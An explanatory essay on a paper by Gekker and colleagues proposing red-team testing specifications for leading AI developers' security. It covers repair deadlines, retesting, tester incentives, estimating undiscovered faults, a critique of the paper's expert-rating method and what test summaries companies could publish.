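Gekker and colleagues want specifications to replace terms such as RAND's "substantial" funding with numbers for the person-years of expert work the test needs, the money the team can spend and the time it has. They also want the specifications to state which tactics are permitted and when the defenders must not know about the test. They don't propose amounts, and they accept that companies may reject rules that are too rigid.

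**Repair deadlines.** The paper's example deadlines are two weeks for urgent faults and four weeks for high-priority ones. The federal organisation in CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise took more than two weeks to install one patch, so it would have missed the shorter deadline. Even two weeks may be too long for some faults. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. This drop matters most for faults that outsiders can also find, such as an outdated public server. The company has a little more time to fix a fault that only an employee could reach.

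Other repairs take longer than four weeks, such as redesigning how the company stores encryption keys. The head of security could set one deadline for a temporary barrier and another for the permanent repair. The testers should decide how urgent each fault is, because a manager who is about to miss a deadline might otherwise relabel the fault as minor. Gekker and colleagues concede that a specification can't enforce its own deadlines and that enforcement would take company policy or regulation.

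Gekker and colleagues want testers to check a company's repairs because some may fail. If a company makes 20 repairs and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, on average two will fail, and the chance that all of them work is only 12 per cent. The original testers can repeat the attack exactly, but someone else should also try variations, because engineers may have blocked only the command in the testers' report and left the underlying fault. When several faults have the same cause, the company may need to change the system's design.

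**Rewards.** A firm on a fixed fee has little reason to continue once it has found one route to the marker file. A firm paid for each fault can report one fault as ten. The head of security could pay a bonus for each separate route to the file and let an outside expert decide which routes count as separate. Gekker and colleagues suggest offering financial and reputational rewards for thorough work, keeping a list of approved elite firms, and varying attack strategies between exercises.

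She can also measure thoroughness by hiring two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it may have found about half of all the faults there are:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25 faults, which leaves about five that both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the easy faults, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so five is best treated as a minimum.

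Red-team specifications ranked third for cost-effectiveness with a score of 1.27, behind a hub of security resources (2.29) and protocols for auditing AI companies (1.74). The paper's table places red-team specifications second only because it leaves out one item.

Each proposal's score is its average importance divided by the effort it needs and by one more than the number of similar existing projects. The researchers invited 30 people to early interviews and spoke to five. Fourteen experts then rated importance at a workshop, and seven others rated effort. The researchers converted the importance ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single top rating can raise the average a lot. The proposal for red-team specifications averaged 18 for importance. Assuming all 14 experts rated it, if one had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen to about 11.6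 and its final score to about 0.82, which would have ranked it fifth.

The experts also disagreed about this proposal more than about any of the other 19 whose scores the paper lists in detail. Staff of Irregular, which would profit from stricter tests, helped design the interviews and the workshop. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that specifications should come before other work. The arguments for deadlines and retesting don't depend on the ranking, since a company gains little from finding a fault if it doesn't fix it.

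### What a company can publish

An attacker could use a description of the route, the names of the products involved or the alarm thresholds. It would help him much less to know that six testers reached a file in thirteen weeks. The head of security could therefore publish a short summary once her engineers have repaired the urgent faults. A summary of an invented repeat of her first test might contain the following.

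| Subject | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | The firm's name, who chose it, and that six people worked for four months | The testers' own names |
| Adversary and starting point | A criminal group with no access at the start | The study of the company's weaknesses |
| Scope | Staff, offices and network included; suppliers excluded, with the reason | Hours when few people are on duty |
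| Result | The team reached the marker file in the thirteenth week | The route |
| Detection | An analyst saw one login and closed the ticket | What sets off each alarm |
| Repairs | 20 faults found, 17 repaired on time, 2 repaired late, 1 still open | What the open fault is |
| Retest | Another team checked all 19 repairs, and 18 held | Which repair failed |

The testers should confirm in writing that the summary matches their full report, because a company could otherwise leave out the worst finding. The board should see everything. Gekker and colleagues suggest several levels of disclosure and vetted assessors for sensitive material, so that companies can't use trade secrets as a reason to limit a test. For example, a company might describe an unfixed fault to a government customer but not to the public.

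Technical lessons are harder to share. CISA can describe an attack on an infrastructure operator in detail because there are many operators and it doesn't name the one it attacked. With only five leading AI developers, a random guess would be right one time in five, and details about the computing cluster would probably identify the company. An outside body could instead combine several developers' results, as CISA and the National Security Agency did in October 2023 when they described common configuration mistakes across large organisations. Mitch and colleagues suggest similar advisories for AI companies, with the tested company's consent. Combined results would help engineers but hide which company did worst, so each developer would still need to publish its own summary.

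Secrecy also protects less than it may seem to. Anthropic's full roadmap is available to every full-time employee, so a capable state might get it by recruiting one of them or stealing an account. Redacting the public version keeps the details from less capable attackers, but also from customers and researchers who want to judge the company's security. That may be justified for a list of missing defences, but it is harder to justify for the number of tests a company ran last year or the share of faults it repaired on time.

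If only one developer publishes such a summary, that developer may look less secure than its competitors, because readers will see its 20 faults and none of theirs. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish the same few items each year.
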